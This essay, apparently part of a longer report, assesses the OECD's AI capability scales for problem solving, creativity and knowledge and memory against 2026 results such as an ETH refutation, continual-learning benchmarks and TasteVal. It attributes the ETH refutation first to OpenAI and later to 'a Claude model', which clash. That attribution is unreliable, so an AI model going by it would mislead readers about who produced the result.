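OpenAI's algorithm will not help with practical tasks such as drawing up a rota. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it tries every combination unless the problem has at least $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. The hypothesis concerns the worst case, as Cook notes in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (2026), and existing solvers already cope with many large practical problems. Proving a theorem about all formulas is evidently a different skill from solving a particular formula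 with 50 variables.

The problem-solving scale sorts problems mainly by how they are presented to the system, and much less by how hard they are to solve. Olympiad questions and the Exponential Time Hypothesis are both stated in standard mathematical terms, which puts them at level 2. The results overturn the judgement that LLMs belong nearer level 1 in the kinds of problem they can handle, but they can't by themselves establish level 3.

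A rating of 3 for mathematics and science now seems reasonable. The scale compares level 3's technical problems to word problems in standardised human tests, and the OECD itself wrote in 2025 that ChatGPT could outperform most students on tests like PISA. The best models are also much less brittle than before. But proving theorems doesn't show that a model can handle the social problems in level 3, such as working out why two people fell out. Nor does it show that a model can use common sense to reason about physical objects in space, which the OECD listed as an open challenge, or notice problems that nobody has described.

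### Value, novelty and surprise

In the lower half of the creativity scale, a system's level depends on what it produces. Level 1 requires *value*, which means the output is useful or relevant, as a good copy can be. Level 2 also requires *novelty*, which means the output differs from what follows directly from the system's training or programming. Level 3 also requires *surprise*, which means the output differs greatly from the training data and from what people expect. Producing a portrait of a current head of state in the style of the Dutch masters is a level 2 task, and winning a video game with an unexpected strategy is a level 3 task.

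Level 4 concerns the creative process. The system explores, refines its work and adapts it to the occasion about as well as most people do when they write a wedding speech. Chatbots already write wedding speeches, so the standard must be higher than a passable attempt, as with dialogue on the language scale. The system would have to choose the right events from the couple's lives and be funny about them without upsetting anyone.

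### Why a program from 2017 came top

AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go from the rules alone, by playing against itself. A neural network suggested moves and estimated who was winning, while a search procedure looked ahead. The OECD gave it a 3 because its strategies were effective and surprising. It could not have copied those strategies from people, because it studied no human games.

AlphaZero meets the three criteria well but fits the rest of the level 3 description badly. Systems at that level are also supposed to generalise skills to new tasks and integrate ideas across domains, but Google trained a separate copy of AlphaZero for each game, and the chess copy can't play shogi. The experts evidently gave surprise more weight than breadth, since they rated LLMs, which have great breadth but produce few surprises, at level 2.

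They argue that LLMs work with probabilities learned from human writing, and so are "unable to generate outputs substantially distinct from existing human knowledge". The third chapter of the OECD's report is less definite. It first says that novelty and surprise are apparent in recent foundation models (large general-purpose models, which include LLMs), then that most generative systems struggle to produce surprise. Both statements can be true if these systems produce surprise occasionally but not reliably. That would justify withholding a 3, but not describing LLMs as "unable" to produce such outputs.

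### Can a model trained on human text go beyond it?

A model that has learned which words usually follow which will typically write something ordinary, but that doesn't mean it can never write something original. A proof can be new even if every step is familiar, and human mathematicians also learn mostly from what other people have written. If a program can check the results, a system can also make many attempts and keep the rare one that works.

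Reasoning models do not learn only by imitation, either. Valmeekam and colleagues speculated that OpenAI had trained o1 in much the same way as AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, with reasoning steps in place of moves. If so, the contrast between AlphaZero and LLMs was already weakening when the experts relied on it.

A Claude model's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis disproves the claim in its strong form. Computer scientists had built on the hypothesis for almost 30 years, and the result is valuable, new and about as surprising as a result in the field can be. One result is not enough to justify a level, but 许 reports that AI companies have recently solved hundreds of mathematical problems. In mathematics, the case for rating LLMs a 3 is now at least as strong as it was for AlphaZero in board games.

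I would not extend that to fiction or music on this evidence. A proof checker can confirm whether an unusual mathematical idea is correct, but there is no equivalent for a short story. Even on formal tasks, models often use familiar methods. Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini often solved Blocksworld by putting every block on the table and building up from there, an effective but well-known method.

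The upper levels of the creativity scale also remain largely unreached. Before publication, OpenAI asked Ryan Williams, a computer scientist at MIT, to lead the checking and presentation of its proof, and Williams recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi. Impagliazzo found the first version completely unreadable, so the team prepared a clearer one. Level 4 includes fitting work to its audience, which people had to do here. Level 5 requires a system to choose its own goals, but two people had posed this question in 1999.

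## Knowledge, learning and memory: a rating based on system design

Christian Lebiere, who wrote the OECD scale for knowledge, learning and memory, rated AI systems by analysing what their design allows them to store, retrieve and learn. This kind of analysis can show, without a test, that a program that keeps its records in fixed tables can't learn anything from a novel.

The advantage of this method over benchmarks is that developers can't tune a model to it, and the rating changes only when the designs do. But a design shows what a system can do in principle, not how well it does it. Lebiere therefore proposed several quantitative measures that researchers had yet to develop. They would cover how efficiently a system stores and retrieves memories, how well it finds those relevant to a situation, what it can learn and how accurately it generalises, how well it seeks information that serves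 its goals, and how many kinds of task it can use its knowledge for.

### From databases to human-like memory

Cognitive scientists distinguish declarative knowledge, which people can put into words, such as the date of a battle, from procedural knowledge, which underlies skills such as riding a bike. Some AI programs store the two separately. Soar, a program modelled on human cognition, gives "how-to" knowledge its own long-term memory, as *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (2022) explains. An LLM stores both the date of the battle and the ability to write a sonnet about it in the same place, its weights, which are the billions of numbers that training adjusts.

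| Level | What the system does | Typical tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stores structured records and retrieves them exactly, like a database | Accounting, managing schedules |
| 2 | Searches loosely organised information by statistical association, like a search engine | Online shopping, gathering news |
| 3 | Learns meanings from massive datasets and generalises to new situations, but not in real time | Writing stories, summarising, programming |
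| 4 | Learns step by step from the world and from other agents, and focuses on gaps in its knowledge | Household tasks, supporting elderly people |
| 5 | Combines many kinds of knowledge, learning and memory as flexibly as people do, without hallucinating | Scientific research, public policy, arguing legal cases |

LLMs fit level 3 closely. They can summarise a document written after their training ended, which takes generalisation and not just lookup. They need enormous amounts of data, and their weights normally stay fixed while people use them. The description of level 3 includes both limits, so neither counts against the rating, and an LLM that knew twice as much would still be rated 3.

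To reach level 4, a system has to learn incrementally through interaction, notice what it doesn't know, and balance exploring against using what it has already learned. The OECD found that no AI agent had shown these abilities by November 2024. Level 4's typical tasks are physical, so a program without a body can't do them however well it learns, and evidence about software agents has to come from other kinds of work.

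### A fact told today and needed next month

Suppose a bookkeeper tells an AI assistant in December that a client has a new billing address. When the bookkeeper asks for an invoice in January, the assistant could get the address right in three ways.

The LLM could still have the December message in its prompt, the text it reads before it answers. The message stays there if the bookkeeper continues the same conversation and the conversation hasn't grown too long. In a new conversation, the LLM no longer has the address.

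An AI system could have an external memory store. Software saves a note in December, searches the notes in January and adds the relevant one to the prompt. This works across conversations, but only if the software saved the right note, finds it again and doesn't also retrieve outdated information, such as an old address.

Or the developer could train the model further, so that its weights change and it produces the new address without any note. The danger is that new training damages old knowledge. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark paper, traces this problem to research from 1989, which found that a neural network could overwrite what it had learned earlier. The paper describes each step of learning with one formula:

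$$(\theta_{n+1}, s_{n+1}) = U_n(\theta_n, s_n, e_n)$$

Here θ is the weights, s is what the system stores outside the weights, such as notes, and e is new experience. U is the procedure that turns experience into changes to θ or s. Writing to an external store changes s but not θ, while further training changes θ. A message that exists only in the current prompt changes neither, so the system doesn't retain it.

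Researchers disagree about whether notes count as learning. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) argues that a system can keep learning without constant changes to its weights if it updates its stored knowledge and improves its rules for managing that knowledge. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, regard long prompts and external search as workarounds that hide the lack of a real memory. They say long prompts take a lot of computation and don't scale to tasks that need weeks of accumulated context. They suggest that a real memory might be an add-on module that continually adjusts the weights. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, also says that models use long prompts and retrieval to "fake persistence".

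An external memory store should count on the OECD's scale, because Lebiere rated whole systems and the description of level 4 doesn't mention model weights. It also makes no difference to a bookkeeper where an address is stored, as long as the invoice arrives. Whether agents with such stores learn reliably matters more for the rating.

### Do agents learn on the job?

Agents can learn something from experience. *Learning on the Job* (2026) gave agents an external memory that recorded whether their attempts had succeeded, along with later corrections. With this memory, Mistral Large succeeded on a single attempt 2.6 times as often as it did with retrieval from a fixed store. The agents also solved 22 of 84 previously unsolved tasks, and one model's accumulated notes helped another model. This is incremental learning through interaction, which the OECD had not seen in any agent in 2024.

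Notes can also hold skills, at least those that someone can write down, but storing skills this way can cause problems. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) describes an agent that learns a rule for repairing code that fails on extreme inputs and saves it in a shared memory. The rule later appears in prompts for sorting tasks, where it may not belong.

*Continual Learning Exam* is a harder test. More than 50 professionals wrote its 120 tasks, which are based on 89 job roles. Each task has five assignments that build on one another. The agents could keep notes and reusable skills from one task to the next, but their weights stayed frozen. The best system, Anthropic's Claude Code running Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the assignments and completed all five in 23.3% of the tasks when given feedback and a second attempt after a failure. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol passed 33.2% of the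 assignments.

These scores depend on both memory and general competence, since an agent can fail because it forgot a lesson or because the work was too hard. Early mistakes also reduce the scores sharply, because an agent that fails one assignment never reaches the later ones. Even so, the scores fall far short of the consistent, reliable performance that the OECD requires for a level.

There is less evidence that models can learn by changing their own weights. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Downes, 2026) describes a November 2026 paper by Jiajun Fan and colleagues about an LLM that does this. Fan and colleagues tested it by having it repair a broken version of the model, and larger models did better. That is impressive, but repairing damage is different from learning a client's new address in conversation and still knowing it a month later.

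A rating of 3 therefore still seems right for late 2026, but for a different reason. In 2024, the OECD could say that agents didn't learn incrementally at all. Some agents now do, but not reliably.

### Separate scores for knowledge and memory

Hendrycks and colleagues measured similar abilities by testing them. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Using a leading theory of human intelligence, they divide this into ten abilities worth 10 points each. The tests are adapted from those psychologists use on people. To test long-term storage, for instance, the tester might ask the model to recall a shopping list from an earlier conversation or the plot of a film from last weekend.

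| Ability | Maximum | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 10 | 8 | 9 |
| Long-term memory storage | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieval: fluency | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Retrieval: avoiding hallucination | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| All ten abilities | 100 | 27 | 57 |

The total score more than doubled between GPT-4 and GPT-5, but the scores for knowledge and memory rose by only one point out of 30. This supports Lebiere's approach. GPT-5 was much better than GPT-4, but it had the same basic limitation, so a rating based on design would have been the same for both.

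The scores also show how much the OECD's single number leaves out, since a 3 covers both excellent general knowledge and a lack of lasting storage. Reynolds similarly objects that the AGI score gives all ten abilities equal weight, so a system can earn 9 points for speed while remembering nothing between sessions. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) recalculates the scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies the parts instead of adding them, so one very low part greatly lowers the result. GPT-5's score for retrieval is about 40 out of 100 with an ordinary weighted average and 0.3 with the geometric mean. The OECD's rule that a system needs "most aspects" of a level is closer to the ordinary average. However, the OECD's description of level 3 includes the lack of real-time learning, so only people who read the number alone will miss it.

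### A level 5 task that AI can partly do

The OECD lists scientific research as a level 5 task for knowledge, learning and memory. If the levels run in order of difficulty, systems that haven't reached level 4 should be bad at research. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested one part of research, designing experiments and drawing conclusions from the results.

Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as how to select training data. The model under test described each experiment in words, and a separate coding agent, the same in every run, carried it out. The model could keep notes and had up to 40 hours of computing on a single chip, spread over at most five days. They also recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions, at least two per problem, and used the best human attempt at each problem as the standard. If the expert needed 40 hours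 of computing to reach a level of performance and the model needed 20, the model scored 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. OpenAI's o1, whose preview version was among the models the OECD considered, scored 0.07, meaning that the experts needed only about 7% of o1's computing budget to match its final result. The OECD's ordering was reasonable in November 2024, but by October 2026 a model was beating experts at part of a level 5 task without having reached level 4.

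One limit of the result is that the problems came with a clear score that the model could check as it worked. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of the problems, the multiplier for an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few problems the drop could be due to chance. The models were also worse than people at judging the significance of results. The best experts first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result.

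Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the AI submissions by originality. It found none with a newly invented component, and none of the experts' submissions had one either.

TasteVal also leaves out the choice of problem, where AI does worse. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had models read the literature up to 2025 and propose new research, then compared more than 90,000 proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but were far behind on specific approaches. This comparison measures how well a model predicts what researchers will do, so a good idea that nobody pursued would score badly.

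Research is too varied to fit a single level. A model with a notebook but no lasting memory can run five days of experiments. Following a research programme for ten years, and knowing which questions have become worth asking, probably requires more of the capabilities described at levels 4 and 5. The typical tasks are therefore a poor guide to the rating on this scale, as they were for dialogue on the language scale.

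### Can levels be compared across scales?

Several abilities appear on more than one OECD scale, and not always at the same level.

| Ability | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overcoming hallucination | | Metacognition | | Knowledge; language |
| Learning from experience | Social interaction | | Knowledge; problem solving | Language |

Only the knowledge scale explicitly lists a fix for hallucination, at level 5. The language scale instead lists critical thinking at level 5, and the metacognition scale lists critical evaluation of one's own knowledge at level 3. The OECD acknowledges the mismatch, explaining that its experts disagreed about how hard hallucination is to fix, and says that future versions may need to harmonise the scales. It adds that hallucination is only one of several problems AI has to overcome to match people.

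Because of this mismatch, the same improvement could raise a model's rating on one scale but not on another. If a company eliminated hallucination and changed nothing else, its model would be much closer to level 3 on metacognition, where the current rating is 2. On knowledge, it would stay at level 3, because it would have met part of level 5 without meeting level 4.

The AGI scores do not show that improvement. In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 no points for avoiding hallucination, the same as GPT-4. They found that both models hallucinated frequently, though a zero doesn't mean that everything a model wrote was false. GPT-5 is now more than a year old, so its score is weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

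The OECD's treatment of memory is also inconsistent. It credited GPT-4o with "strong social memory skills" on the social interaction scale, where a level 2 system applies what it learns in one encounter to the next. On the knowledge scale, it put the same kind of model at level 3 and said such systems lack real-time learning. The OECD may count recalling earlier remarks in a conversation as social memory but not as learning, though it doesn't explain the difference.

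The OECD lists differences in the human standard between scales among the problems to fix, but the standard also varies within this scale. Most adults can do the household tasks at level 4, but few can do the scientific research or argue the legal cases at level 5. Hendrycks and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing AI with a well-educated adult throughout.

These differences matter most when someone combines the scales, as *The OECD AI exposure measure* does. Its total gap for an occupation is meaningful only if a one-level gap in knowledge can be compared with a one-level gap in metacognition. The level descriptions give no basis for that comparison.
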